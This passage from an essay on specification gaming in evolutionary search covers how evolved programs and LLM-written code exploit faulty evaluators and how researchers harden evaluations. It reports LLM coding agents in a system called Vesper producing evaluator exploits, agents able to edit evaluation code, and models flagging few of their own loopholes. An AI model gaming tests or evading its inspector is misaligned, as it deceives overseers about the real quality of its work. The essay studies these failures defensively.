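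A single missed exploit could spread through Vesper's populations. Vesper keeps up to five separate populations, called islands, with at most five programs each. In 70% of selections, it draws the parent from the top fifth of an island, which is just one program on a full island. An undetected exploit that scored high enough to be that program would therefore produce most of the island's offspring, and Vesper would later copy it to a neighbouring island. Even if the inspector had an independent 99% chance of catching each exploit, it would have a 23% chance of missing at least one in a run with 26 exploits.

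The zero for the cheaper model may be too low, because the same model wrote and inspected the code and might overlook its own exploits. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models to score highly under simulated regulations, then asked them to criticise their own strategies. On average, the models flagged only 37% of the loopholes they had found. But the cheaper model also produced no impossible scores in Vesper's runs without an inspector, which supports the conclusion that it exploited the evaluator less.

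### Is evolution or the language model responsible?

A search can end up with an exploit even without evolution. Suppose an LLM writes an exploit in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and the exploit outscores everything else. Someone who asks for 1,000 independent solutions and keeps the top scorer has a 63% chance of keeping an exploit. Evolution also turns an exploit into a parent, so later candidates inherit it, and can assemble an exploit in stages if each stage raises the score.

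The second effect can be large. If an exploit needs two changes and an LLM has a 1 in 100 chance of making each, independent attempts succeed about once in 10,000. If the first change already improves the score, evolution can find it in about 100 attempts, keep it, and find the second in about 100 more. If the first change doesn't improve the score, as with half of a false list class, selection doesn't favor keeping it, and evolution helps little.

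In the cache study, the exploit seems to owe more to selection than to the language model. It was a short deletion that GenProg could have made if the ending had been a separate instruction, and Poudel and colleagues used a fairly small LLM with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. A rare slip would have been enough to produce it. If the model dropped the ending in 1 of every 700 edits, about half of all 500-iteration runs would contain such an edit, and the deletion appeared in two of the four runs. The evaluator then gave it almost the highest possible score, regardless of why the model had made it.

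Vesper's figures point more towards the LLM as the source of the exploits. Flagged candidates could not become parents, so the 7.8% and 16.6% are mostly new exploits rather than inherited ones, unless the inspector missed something in the parent. However, a coding agent runs tests and revises its code before submitting it, so each candidate may already be the result of a small search against the evaluator.

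Poudel and colleagues recommend LLMs with better reasoning, which they argue are more likely to follow rules that the software does not enforce. But Ishibashi and colleagues found more exploits with their stronger model and argue that detection becomes more necessary as models become more capable. Both could be right, because a weaker model may break rules by accident more often while a stronger one writes more exploits that work. Poudel's team did not test its recommendation, and Ishibashi's team compared only two models on one problem.

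Liu and colleagues come closest to separating the two causes. They built 72 simulated rule systems, including real regulations with their later amendments removed, and had an LLM propose strategies that would score well under the rules. The prompts did not ask for loopholes. In one method the LLM wrote each strategy independently, and in another it combined and mutated a population of strategies. Both methods had the same total number of attempts. The table shows the share of known loopholes that each method found.

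| Rule systems | Independent sampling | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| 32 based on real regulations | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| 20 invented, with planted loopholes | 44.2% | 52.4% |
| The same 20, moved to fictional worlds | 60.6% | 59.5% |

On two of the three sets, evolution found almost exactly as many loopholes as independent sampling, which suggests that the LLM could already propose most of them without selection. Evolution did find them sooner. On the real regulations, the first strategy evolution discovered matched 43% of the known loopholes, compared with 34% for independent sampling. Evolution's strategies were slightly more likely to match none of the known loopholes (21% against 16%).

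These strategies were plans in ordinary language, and another LLM judged their consequences, so the result may not carry over to evolved code. One wrong character can make a program fail completely, which could make gradual improvement more valuable. A direct test would take an evaluator with a known loophole, give the same LLM the same number of edits with and without selection, and count how often each method exploited the loophole. Repeating the test with random edits in place of the LLM's would show how much the LLM contributes.

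## Making the evaluation harder to exploit

A gap in an evaluator rewards an exploit whether a random mutation or a language model produced it, so most repairs work against both. Improving the measurement is often enough, without changing the goal. None of the usual methods blocks all five routes to an exploit, and some fail in ways that are easy to miss.

### Changing the conditions between trials

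Experimenters can prevent many exploits by randomising any detail of the test that a candidate could learn instead of the task. This worked in the experiment that alternated food and poison, and it also works for starting positions, obstacles and input numbers. Varying the starting position can also expose simulator exploits that depend on an exact one. Randomising doesn't fix a poor measure of success, because a tall tower can still score well by falling over, whatever its starting angle.

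Each candidate has to be tested under several versions of a random condition. Suppose a fragile controller scores 100 in half of all conditions and 0 in the rest, while a sound one always scores 80. In a single trial, the fragile controller wins half the time. If the evaluator averages ten trials, the fragile controller has to score 100 in at least nine of them to win, which happens about 1% of the time. In a large population, a few fragile controllers will still get lucky, so it helps to score parents again each time they breed.

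Randomly chosen test conditions can still repeat. A program usually draws random numbers from a generator that starts from a stored number, the seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers. If the evaluator resets the seed for every candidate to make the experiment repeatable, every generation faces the same conditions and can adapt to them. Using a new seed for each generation avoids this. Candidates within a generation can still share a seed, so that none scores higher because it drew easier conditions.

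Deciding how much to vary the test conditions is harder. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, write that robust robot controllers require varied starting states and sensor noise, but that researchers lacked methods for choosing suitable ranges. A narrow range can leave a cue that controllers can exploit, while a wide one can make the task too hard for them to evolve a solution.

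### Minimal simulations

Random variation can also protect against a faulty simulator, as Jakobi (1997) explains in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*. No simulator gets everything right, but a controller will still work on the real robot if the simulator is roughly right about the few features the controller depends on. The experimenter therefore models a small set of features, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands, and varies everything else randomly from trial to trial. A controller that relies on the randomised features will do well in some trials and badly in others, so selection favours controllers that ignore them. The modelled features also vary slightly between trials, by about as much as the model could be wrong.

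Varying conditions only within a trial is not enough, because evolved programs can exploit noise that is present in every trial. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey gave a simulated robot much more noise than the real one had, and controllers evolved that used the noise. These controllers scored reliably in the simulator but failed badly on the real robot.

Jakobi's first test of the method used the Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. It had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The robot's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so for most of the route they can't distinguish a T-maze from a straight corridor. Jakobi therefore simulated only corridors. At the end of the first one, the simulation turned the robot 90 degrees and put it in the middle of a second corridor.

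This trick put a solid wall behind the simulated robot where a real maze has an opening. Jakobi made readings from that stretch of wall useless by setting them to the maximum in some trials, low in others and random in others. He also varied the corridors' width from 13 to 23 cm, the robot's starting angle, the length of the lit section and a bias in the wheel speeds. Each controller's score was its average over ten trials.

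An evolved controller then completed all 60 of its trials on the real robot, 20 in each of three corridors. One corridor was 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation. Jakobi calculates that running the same evolution on a real robot would have taken over 17 months, compared with about four hours on his computer.

In the second test, a camera that moved around an arena on an overhead frame had to approach a white triangle rather than a white square. Controllers evolved on the real machine were only about 80% reliable, and they failed completely when researchers added flashing lights. Jakobi assumed very little about the light in his simulation. On a scale from 0 to 15, points on the black walls could have any brightness up to 13, and points on the white shapes were 14 or 15. Brightness varied within those limits in a different way in each trial. Under the flashing lights, the controller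 evolved in this simulation succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left.

These results are impressive, but each comes from a single controller that Jakobi calls typical. They show that a very crude simulation can produce behaviour that works in reality, but not how often it does. Even 60 successes in 60 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 5%.

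Jakobi identifies two ways the method can fail. First, the experimenter has to find every false feature before randomising it, and some are subtle. For example, if a sensor returns values between 0 and 13, the pattern in which the simulator picks those values may be false even if the limits are right. Second, too much variation can stop evolution altogether. In the shape task, Jakobi first used the type of network that had evolved on the real machine, and repeated runs failed to produce a reliable controller.

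### Scoring how well a behaviour transfers

With a minimal simulation, the experimenter uses the real robot only after the search is over. In the transferability approach, the experimenter tests a few candidates on the real robot during the search and uses the results to guide it. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes this as making the algorithm aware of the simulation's limits.

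Testing every candidate on a real robot would be too slow. Jakobi cites an experiment in which 100 generations of simple obstacle avoidance took 65 hours. The transferability approach tests only a few candidates on the robot and uses the results to train a statistical model, which predicts how well other candidates will transfer from simulation to the robot. The model's inputs are descriptors, which are measurements of a candidate's behaviour taken in simulation. The search then optimises both the score in simulation and the predicted transfer.

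An invented example shows why it needs both.

| Gait | Distance in simulator | Distance on real robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing | 2.0 m | 0.3 m | 1.7 m |
| Walking | 1.2 m | 1.1 m | 0.1 m |
| Standing still | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |

A search for distance alone picks the bouncing gait, and a search for transfer alone picks the robot that stands still. If the algorithm keeps every gait that no other gait beats on both measures, it keeps those two and the walking gait, which the experimenter can then choose.

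The approach's developers and their colleagues have also applied it to other walking problems. *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, by Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues, used predicted transfer as one of several objectives for walking on a small humanoid robot, the DARwIn-OP. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) used predicted transfer to reduce the time it takes to collect many different walking gaits in a single run.

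The approach prevents candidates from exploiting simulator errors only as far as the model's predictions can be trusted. After a handful of real tests, the model has little data on unfamiliar behaviour, and the search may move towards candidates whose transfer the model overestimates. The model is then part of the evaluation and can itself be exploited. Experimenters can limit this by testing some of the best predicted candidates on the robot and updating the model with the results. Testing on a real robot also won't correct a poor fitness measure. If a tall body can score well by falling over in simulation, it can do the same in reality.

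### Tests that the search never uses

Candidates can adapt too closely to the cases used to score them. Pinville, Koos and colleagues note in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* that researchers usually assess controllers in one or a few environments, which does not guarantee good performance elsewhere. A held-out test measures performance on other cases directly, because its result does not affect which candidates reproduce. It can reveal that the original cases cover too little of the task or contain cues that are absent elsewhere.

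In program repair, a patch is overfitted if it passes the given tests but doesn't properly fix the program. For example, one GenProg patch removed a web server's support for POST requests.

Suppose 100 patches pass the original tests, 10 of them correct and 90 overfitted. The experimenter adds ten new tests, each with an independent 20% chance of catching an overfitted patch. An overfitted patch then has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of passing all ten. About ten overfitted patches remain alongside the ten correct ones, so the share of correct patches rises from 10% to about 50%.

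New tests help much less if they miss the same faults as the old ones. If 30 of the 90 overfitted patches have faults that no test of this kind can detect, only about 22% of the patches that survive ten new tests are correct. Even an unlimited number of such tests would raise that to only 25%. Different kinds of test therefore help more than additional tests of the same kind.

Reusing a held-out test also makes it less reliable, because the test becomes part of the selection process. In the example, someone who rejects each overfitted patch that fails and tries another would find one that passes after about nine attempts.

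A test can be called held-out and still be part of the search, as in the study of cache policies by Poudel and colleagues. Candidates that pass a short first stage go on to a second, which uses held-out questions. But the second-stage score makes up 75% of a candidate's fitness, so the search can adapt to those questions too.

In a separate check, Poudel and colleagues tested an early policy that had evolved while discarding only 12% of the cache and had scored 85.5. It fell about 20 points behind existing methods with 25% discarded and about 40 points behind with 83% discarded. The researchers then changed both the setting used for evolution and the information available to the policies. The final policy ranked first among the methods they compared in all 12 combinations of two language models, two prompt lengths and three settings that discarded at least 75% of the cache. It did less well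 at understanding long documents, which the search had not measured.

### Valid output and separate files

Before an evaluator asks how good an answer is, it can check that the answer is of the permitted kind. For policies that select individual tokens, Poudel and colleagues check not only the number of positions but also that none repeats and none lies outside the prompt. In Python, the full check could be:

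```python
def valid(positions, prompt_length, budget):
    return (len(positions) == budget
            and len(set(positions)) == budget
            and all(0 <= p < prompt_length for p in positions))
```

The last line also excludes negative numbers. Python counts these back from the end of the list, so −1 and 4,095 could refer to the same token in a prompt of 4,096 tokens.

Their rules are looser for policies that keep whole chunks of 20 tokens. The kept positions must be unique, within range and equal in number across a batch of prompts, but the code that selects the chunks also sets how many to keep. A policy that kept every chunk would pass, so the rules are safe only if candidates can't change that code. An upper limit on the number of chunks would be safer. For a budget of 491 tokens, the limit would be 25 chunks, or 500 tokens.

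Validity checks reject answers that should never receive a score, such as an empty list in place of a sorted one, but they can't detect a bad answer in the right format. The check must not run code that the candidate controls, as it would with the list that returned a false length. Instead, the candidate can write its answer as plain numbers in a text file, which a separate process reads to build its own list.

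Running candidates and the evaluator in separate processes also prevents much of the tampering, provided that candidates cannot write to the evaluator's code, reference answers or records. Candidates must also be separated from each other, or one can change another's score. Ishibashi and colleagues gave each coding agent in Vesper its own Git worktree, a separate working directory attached to a shared code repository. This lets agents work in parallel without overwriting each other's files.

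However, Vesper's starting code includes the evaluation code, so each agent's directory seems to contain a copy that the agent can edit. Separate worktrees stop an agent from changing the other agents' copies, but its own score is safe only if it is computed with a copy the agent can't reach. Worktrees also share the repository's internal data, and they were designed to keep work organized, not to contain a program that tampers with files.

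An experimenter can test the separation between the evaluator and the candidates by regularly scoring two control programs, one known to be correct and one known to be broken. If the broken program passes, something has changed the evaluator. Running both controls after every 100 candidates adds only 2% to the number of evaluations. This check will miss tampering that affects only the tampering program's own score.

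### Slower checks and direct observation

A precise evaluator may be too slow for the whole search but fast enough to check the best candidates. Suppose a rough simulation takes 1 second and an exact one takes 100. Running the exact version on 100,000 candidates would take 116 days, while running it on the top 100 would take less than three hours. This removes much of the opportunity to exploit the fast simulator's faults if the slow version doesn't share them.

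If the check comes only at the end, an exploit may already have spread so widely that all of the top 100 candidates fail. It is better to recheck a few winners in every generation and replace their scores before they reproduce. Rechecking five candidates in each of 100 generations would take about 14 hours of exact simulation.

A second simulator can serve the same purpose even if it isn't slower or more exact than the first. Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, used two simulators to evolve whole-body movement for the Nao humanoid robot. An exploit that depends on one simulator's collision code will probably fail in another. But if both simulators make the same simplification, such as a perfectly rigid floor, any exploit that depends on it will work in both.

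Watching a candidate can reveal faults that no one has thought to measure. Krčah had to watch his creatures move before he could tell why his second measure of jumping had failed. Watching can also correct a false alarm. Lehman and colleagues recount that Cully's team could not explain how a robot walked without its feet touching the ground until they watched a video of it walking on its elbows.

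A sensible measurement rule can leave a gap. In the same case, the evaluator ignored the first few tenths of a second to measure the robot's settled gait. The robot turned onto its back in that time, so any contact its feet made at the start did not count. This did not harm Cully's experiment, but other robots might use an unmeasured period to gain speed or height.

Video does little to reveal an exploit when the behaviour looks right. One network made almost perfect choices by alternating between eating and not eating, and the clue to the exploit was that the network had hardly any connections. An experimenter may therefore need to inspect the program as well as its behaviour. Nobody can inspect every candidate in a large run, which is why Vesper uses a second agent to do it.

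### Constraints and penalties

Once an evaluator can detect an unwanted behaviour, the experimenter has to decide what the behaviour should cost. With a penalty, a candidate's score is

F − λc

where F is the score for the task, c is the amount of unwanted behaviour and λ is the cost per unit. An exploit that gains g still pays whenever g is greater than λc. With a hard constraint, the evaluator rejects a candidate that exceeds a limit, whatever else the candidate achieves.

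A robot might score 10 points per metre and move faster by dragging its body along the floor. If dragging for 4 seconds gains it 12 points, a penalty of 2 points per second deducts only 8, leaving the robot 4 points ahead. Raising the penalty to 4 points per second deducts 16, so the robot loses 4 points by dragging.

The higher penalty seems to solve the problem, but evolution can change how long the robot drags its body. Suppose the gain is 6√c points for c seconds, which gives the same 12 points at 4 seconds. The net gain is then

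6√c − λc

which is largest when c = 9/λ², where it equals 9/λ. With λ = 4, the best robot drags its body for just over half a second, gains 4.5 points and pays 2.25. Doubling λ again would halve the profit without removing it. The higher penalty also makes the exploit shorter and harder to notice.

This result depends on how the gain varies with the time spent dragging. If every second of dragging gained 3 points, any penalty above 3 points per second would end it. The penalty has to exceed the largest gain per unit of bad behaviour that evolution can find, which experimenters rarely know in advance.

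A hard constraint suits requirements that make the score meaningless if a candidate breaks them. A cache policy that keeps too many tokens has not done the task, and neither has a program that alters its reference answers. A penalty is better for things the designer would trade against performance, such as a robot's energy use. If an extra metre is worth 20 joules to the designer, using 15 joules to gain one is a good trade.

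Hard constraints can also stop the search from getting started. If only one random robot in 10,000 keeps its body off the floor, a first generation of 1,000 will usually contain no valid robot, and selection will have no basis for preferring one robot to another. One solution is to rank every valid robot above every invalid one, and to rank the invalid ones by how long they touch the floor. Selection can then favour robots that touch the floor less, but an invalid robot cannot outrank a valid one by travelling farther.

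Even a strict limit applies only to what the evaluator measures. Ofria's organisms got past an absolute rule against fast mutants because they replicated more slowly in the test than in the population. The rule worked only after he tracked replication along each lineage.

### Auditing for unintended channels

Penalizing or removing a candidate changes the environment of the others, so it may give candidates a new way to signal to each other. None of the experiments on digital organisms described earlier shows organisms signalling through a penalty, so checking for this is a precaution. The check makes most sense where individuals interact, live under the same rules for many generations and gain by coordinating.

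The experimenter first lists every part of the system's state that changes when a penalty, pause or removal takes effect. Comparing the complete system just before and just after the event will catch changes that are easy to forget, such as log entries and the order in which programs run. For each change, the experimenter then asks which programs can detect it and whether any of them would gain by responding. The entries below are hypothetical.

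| State that changes | Who could sense it | Who could gain by responding | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A removal empties a cell | Neighbours that can detect empty cells | A neighbour that divides at once, before its offspring would have to displace a relative | Refill the cell immediately |
| A penalty slows the offender | Neighbours that receive its messages later than usual | A competitor, if offenders have usually found food | Reduce the offender's number of offspring and leave its speed alone |
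| A pause ends at a fixed time | Every offender, because all restart together | Groups that earn more by acting in step | Give each offender a random release time |
| A rejection adds a line to a log | Later candidates that can read the log | A candidate that avoids only the pattern that was caught | Store the log where candidates can't read it |

A change is harmless if organisms can't sense it or don't gain by using it, at least until the rules change. Repairs need checking too. For example, if the simulation refills an empty cell with a special organism, neighbours may be able to recognise that organism by its code.

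The list will probably be incomplete, because physical and software systems have connections that nobody thinks to write down. For example, Thompson did not expect unconnected cells to affect his circuit. An experiment can find some of the missing connections. The experimenter imposes the side effects of a penalty on randomly chosen individuals that have committed no offence, and records what their neighbours do. If the neighbours change their behaviour, they can sense these side effects.

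Individuals can respond to a channel without depending on it. The experimenter can test for dependence by blocking the channel and checking whether their scores fall, as Wischmann, Floreano and Keller did with their robots' second colour.

The audit also applies to systems in which language models write the programs. Vesper lets its agents search a database of earlier attempts, which includes descriptions of the code and ideas for improving it. The designers intended the database to spread useful methods, but it can also spread any exploit that gets past the inspector.

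### A walking score in five versions

Suppose an engineer wants to evolve both the body and the controller of a robot that walks along a course. The engineer first scores each robot by how far its centre moves in ten seconds. The population contains one robot that walks 3 metres and five that score higher by other means.

The bouncer gets free energy from the floor, but only at one time-step setting in the simulator. The tower is 10 metres tall and falls over. A second, jointed tower can also stand up. The crawler drags its body, and the memoriser takes a fixed series of steps that fits only the standard course. All the scores are illustrative distances in metres. Each version of the evaluation keeps the changes made in the earlier ones.

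| Version of the score | Bouncer | Tower | Jointed tower | Crawler | Memoriser | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distance in ten seconds | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 2. Average over five time steps | 1.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 3. Robot collapses, then has time to stand | 1.6 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 4. Only feet may touch the floor | 1.6 | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | 3.5 | 3.0 |
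| 5. New random courses in each generation | 1.6 | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | 0.5 | 3.0 |

In version 2, the bouncer still covers 8 metres at one of the five time steps but covers no distance at the other four. Version 3 uses Sims's method of letting every body collapse before scoring starts. A walker also collapses when its muscles are off, so the engineer gives each robot five seconds to get up before it is scored. The jointed tower stands up in those five seconds and falls over as soon as scoring starts, so the extra time reopens the original loophole.

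Version 4 makes a candidate invalid if anything except a foot touches the floor while the clock is running. This rules out both towers and the crawler. A penalty for body contact would still have allowed a robot to drag its body briefly. The engineer applies the rule only after the time allowed for standing up, since every robot starts on the floor.

Version 5 removes an unintended way to score well. The memoriser beats the walker on the standard course, but its fixed steps rarely fit a new one. If each candidate runs four random courses at each of the five time steps, evaluating it takes 20 simulations instead of one.

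The table leaves out precautions that should be in place from the start. The controller runs in its own process and sends only motor commands, while the evaluator calculates the distance and stores it where the controller can't write. After the search, the engineer tests the best robots on courses that weren't used for selection, repeats the tests with a finer time step, watches the videos, and builds one or two of the robots.

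A robot with a foot at each end of its body could still pass every check by tumbling end over end. It would travel on its feet in both simulation and reality, so the engineer would have no measurement left to correct and would have to decide whether tumbling counts as walking.

### Does patching only select for subtler exploits?

Each repair may remove only the most obvious exploit and leave a less obvious one to win, as happened in several real cases. Krčah's second measure of jumping produced somersaults instead of static towers, Ofria's random inputs led to organisms that evaded the test only some of the time, and a patch to Punch's carbon model exposed another physical error. In the table, the leading exploit beats the walker by 5 metres at first but by only half a metre at the end, when an experimenter could easily mistake it for a better walker.

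But the repairs can end. An exploit comes first only while it outscores the best legitimate solution the search has found, so the engineer in the example could stop after four repairs. Better legitimate solutions also reduce the number of repairs needed. If the engineer had started the search with a robot that walked 4.5 metres, neither the crawler nor the memoriser would have come first.

Lehman and colleagues report several cases in which repairing the evaluation worked. After Sims repaired his simulator, his creatures evolved many physically plausible ways to move, and GenProg eventually produced improved programs after changes to its tests. These cases are reasonable evidence that repairs can work, but they probably make repairs look more reliable than they are, because an exploit too subtle to notice would look like a success.

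Repairs also differ in how many exploits they prevent. With Ofria's final check, organisms gained nothing by behaving differently in a test, whereas a rule against one observed trick is much more likely to leave a variant of that trick available.

The objection is strongest for pass-or-fail tests. A robot that adds 5% to its distance by a trick may still walk well, and a better walker can overtake it. But a faulty patch that passes every test has the highest possible score, so a correct patch can only tie with it. Longer searches then won't favor the correct patch unless a new test is added that the faulty one fails.

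## Changing what selection rewards

The repairs described so far change how an evaluator measures candidates, but the highest-scoring candidates still have the most offspring. Researchers have also changed that rule, mostly to prevent premature convergence, in which a population settles on one kind of solution before the search has found a better one. A successful exploit can also fill the population with one kind of candidate, but keeping the population varied doesn't necessarily lower the exploit's score.

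### Several scores instead of a total

Multi-objective selection compares candidates on several measures without adding them up. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The algorithm favours candidates that no other candidate dominates. In this invented example, a designer wants a lens that focuses light to a small spot, both as designed and when made with ordinary manufacturing errors. The figures are in micrometres.

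| Lens | Spot as designed | Spot as built |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 40 |
| B | 6 | 20 |
| C | 7 | 25 |
| D | 9 | 12 |

Lens B dominates lens C because both of B's spots are smaller. No lens dominates A, B or D. A search for only the smallest designed spot would pick A, which is fragile. Multi-objective selection keeps A, B and D, so the designer can choose among them.

Selecting on several measures at once helps against an exploit only if the exploit scores badly on at least one of them. If the measures are distance and energy use, a tower that falls 5 metres without using its muscles scores better on both than a robot that walks 3 metres. A candidate with the best result on any single measure also stays in the population, however badly it does on the others.

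Adding measures makes candidates harder to rank. If ten measures are independent, a candidate beats a given rival on all ten only about once in 1,024 comparisons. In a population of 100, over 90% of the candidates would then be non-dominated, meaning that no rival beats them on every measure, leaving little basis for selecting among them. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, add that multi-objective algorithms can still get stuck, although a search that has stalled on one measure can sometimes progress on another.

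### Tests in random order

Lexicase selection also avoids using a total score. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) describes how it chooses a parent. The algorithm shuffles the tests and keeps only the candidates that do best on the first one. It then keeps the best of those on the second test, and continues until one candidate remains or the tests run out. If several candidates remain after the last test, it picks one at random. It shuffles the tests again for the next parent.

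Suppose program A makes errors of 0, 5 and 5 on three tests, B makes errors of 5, 0 and 5, and C makes an error of 2 on each. C has the lowest total error, so a tournament based on totals always picks it over the other two. Under lexicase selection, each program is chosen as the parent a third of the time because each is the best on one test. The specialists, A and B, survive, and a later program may combine their abilities.

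Lexicase selection limits the influence of a single faulty test. If nine tests are worth up to 100 points each and a tenth has a loophole worth a million, a program that exploits the loophole but fails the other nine tests still has by far the highest total. When the only other candidate is a legitimate program that does better on those nine, lexicase selection picks the exploit only if the faulty test comes first in the random order, which happens one time in ten. However, selecting by total score is safer if every test is pass-or-fail. The exploit then scores 1 against the legitimate program's 9 and always loses, while lexicase selection still picks it one time in ten.

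Neither rule helps when an exploit passes every test. The GenProg patch that removed support for POST requests would survive selection under any ordering of the original tests, just as a correct patch would.

The evidence for lexicase selection is mainly about how well it solves problems. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) says it has frequently outperformed other methods when researchers evolve programs to pass tests. *The Environmental Discontinuity Hypothesis for Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2022) cites earlier work in which its solutions generalised more often than those from tournament selection. Better generalisation suggests less overfitting, but it doesn't show that lexicase selection rejects deliberate-looking exploits such as deleting files.

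Lexicase selection can also be slow. According to *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017), choosing N parents from N candidates using T tests takes time proportional to TN² in the worst case, compared with TN for tournaments. With 1,000 candidates and 100 tests, that is up to 100 million steps instead of 100,000.

### Rewarding novelty

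Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards behaviour unlike any seen before. Kenneth Stanley conceived it while using Picbreeder, a platform on which people breed pictures by choosing the parents. Lehman and colleagues recount that he was breeding from an image that looked like an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like wheels. He soon had a picture of a car, though he had not set out to make one.

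In the algorithm that he developed with Joel Lehman, the experimenter first decides how to describe behaviour. For a robot in a maze, the description can be the place where it stops. The novelty of candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ, in the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + ... + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

If k is 3 and the nearest robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away, the novelty is 2. If they stopped 10, 12 and 14 units away, it is 12. The archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has already explored.

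Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to control simulated robots and compared three ways of scoring them: by closeness to the goal at the end of the trial, by novelty, and at random. Each robot had six sensors for obstacles and four that showed the direction of the goal. They used two mazes, both with dead ends near the goal. A run could evaluate up to 250,000 robots and succeeded if one finished within five units of the goal.

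| Maze | Closeness to goal | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, a third as many as the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than assigning random scores. A robot had to move away from the goal to get round a wall, and selection removed those that did. Other researchers later reported a similar pattern in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017). In their most difficult maze, a search for the goal failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48.

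How well novelty search works depends on the maze and on how each robot's behaviour is described. In the third maze, which was missing two walls, a robot could reach a new place by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the enclosed hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places could get identical descriptions.

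### A deceptive landscape is not a wrong specification

Researchers call a problem deceptive if following the score leads the search away from the best solution. In the hard maze, the specification was correct, since a robot at the goal got the highest possible score, but the intermediate scores misled the search. When the specification is wrong, the highest score goes to something the designer doesn't want, so a better search only finds the exploit more reliably.

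Falling over can be a dead end on the way to a correct goal, or a sign that the scoring rule needs changing. In a second experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a two-legged robot with a fixed body, and a trial ended when the robot fell. Lunging forward earned some distance, but a robot that walked well went much farther. Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for those from a search that rewarded distance. More than 40% of the distance-based runs ended with gaits of fewer than four steps. The goal in this experiment was correct, and novelty search could get past the dead end. Sims's creatures could keep raising their scores from falling by evolving taller bodies, so his scoring rule needed changing.

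Novelty search would not have changed that rule for him. It still needs a test of success to determine when to stop, and if that test were an average speed of 0.5 m/s, the 10-metre tower would pass it. Novelty search does not avoid simulator faults either, because it rewards a robot for landing somewhere new even if a collision error threw it over a wall.

### One winner for each kind of behaviour

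Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a method, MAP-Elites, that looks for the best candidate of every type. The experimenter chooses features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into ranges, which gives a grid of cells. The algorithm places some random candidates in the grid and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its occupant.
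2. Measure the copy's features and performance.
3. Find the cell that matches its features.
4. Put it there if the cell is empty or the copy performs better than the occupant.

A tall, slow robot therefore never competes with a short, fast one. Mouret and Clune report that the method often finds a better overall winner too, since a good candidate for one cell can descend from a candidate in another. But they call their paper a preliminary draft and warn that its data may change.

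The six-legged robot's gait of walking on its elbows came from such a grid. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, described each gait by the share of time that each foot touched the ground, with five possible values per foot, so the grid had 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. After 40 million evaluations, which took about two weeks on one computer, it held roughly 13,000 gaits.

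The team had expected the cell for gaits in which no foot touched the ground to stay empty, but elbow-walking filled it. A search for the fastest gait would probably have discarded the first clumsy attempts at elbow-walking, but in this cell they had no competition. The gait showed that the software's measure, foot contact, did not fully capture the use of the legs that the team had in mind.

The robot arm that forced its disabled gripper open also evolved under MAP-Elites. It was meant to move a box to as many places on a table as possible. Clumsy pushes could get the box to only some of them. An arm that had jammed its fingers around the box could carry it to many others, so it could fill empty cells, and its mutated descendants could fill more. In both cases the search used a loophole that was easy to notice because it filled a cell that should have been empty.

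MAP-Elites can also limit an exploit that depends on a particular kind of movement, because the exploit takes over only the cells for that movement and the other cells keep their own best solutions. But a program that deletes the reference answers gets a perfect score whatever its features are, so such programs could fill the entire grid.

A varied collection also gives a robot other options when the winner in simulation fails in reality. Cully's robot tries the most promising gait in its map, measures its speed, and adjusts the predictions for similar gaits. It stops when a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the highest speed in the updated predictions. Even the undamaged robot typically needed three trials, which implies that its first choice usually fell short of the simulator's prediction. With a damaged leg, it typically needed eight trials and about a minute.

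### Tests that evolve too

Co-evolution replaces fixed tests with a second population that evolves to expose weak candidates. Lehman and Stanley describe the hoped-for result as an arms race in which each side's improvement pushes the other to improve. They cite several impressive successes, including Sims's contests, but also list common failures.

Such tests could help in the experiment with food and poison. If the food sequences also evolved, and were rewarded for every mistake a network makes, they would soon defeat the network that relied on strict alternation. That network eats whenever it has not just had a reward, so a sequence of only poison would make it wrong every time.

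But the two populations could then start to cycle. Networks that never eat would score perfectly on the all-poison sequence and spread. All-food sequences would defeat those networks and favor ones that always eat. The all-poison sequence would then return, because it defeats networks that always eat. Each side would keep beating its latest opponents, but no network would learn to tell food from poison. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) compares this cycling to an endless game of rock-paper-scissors.

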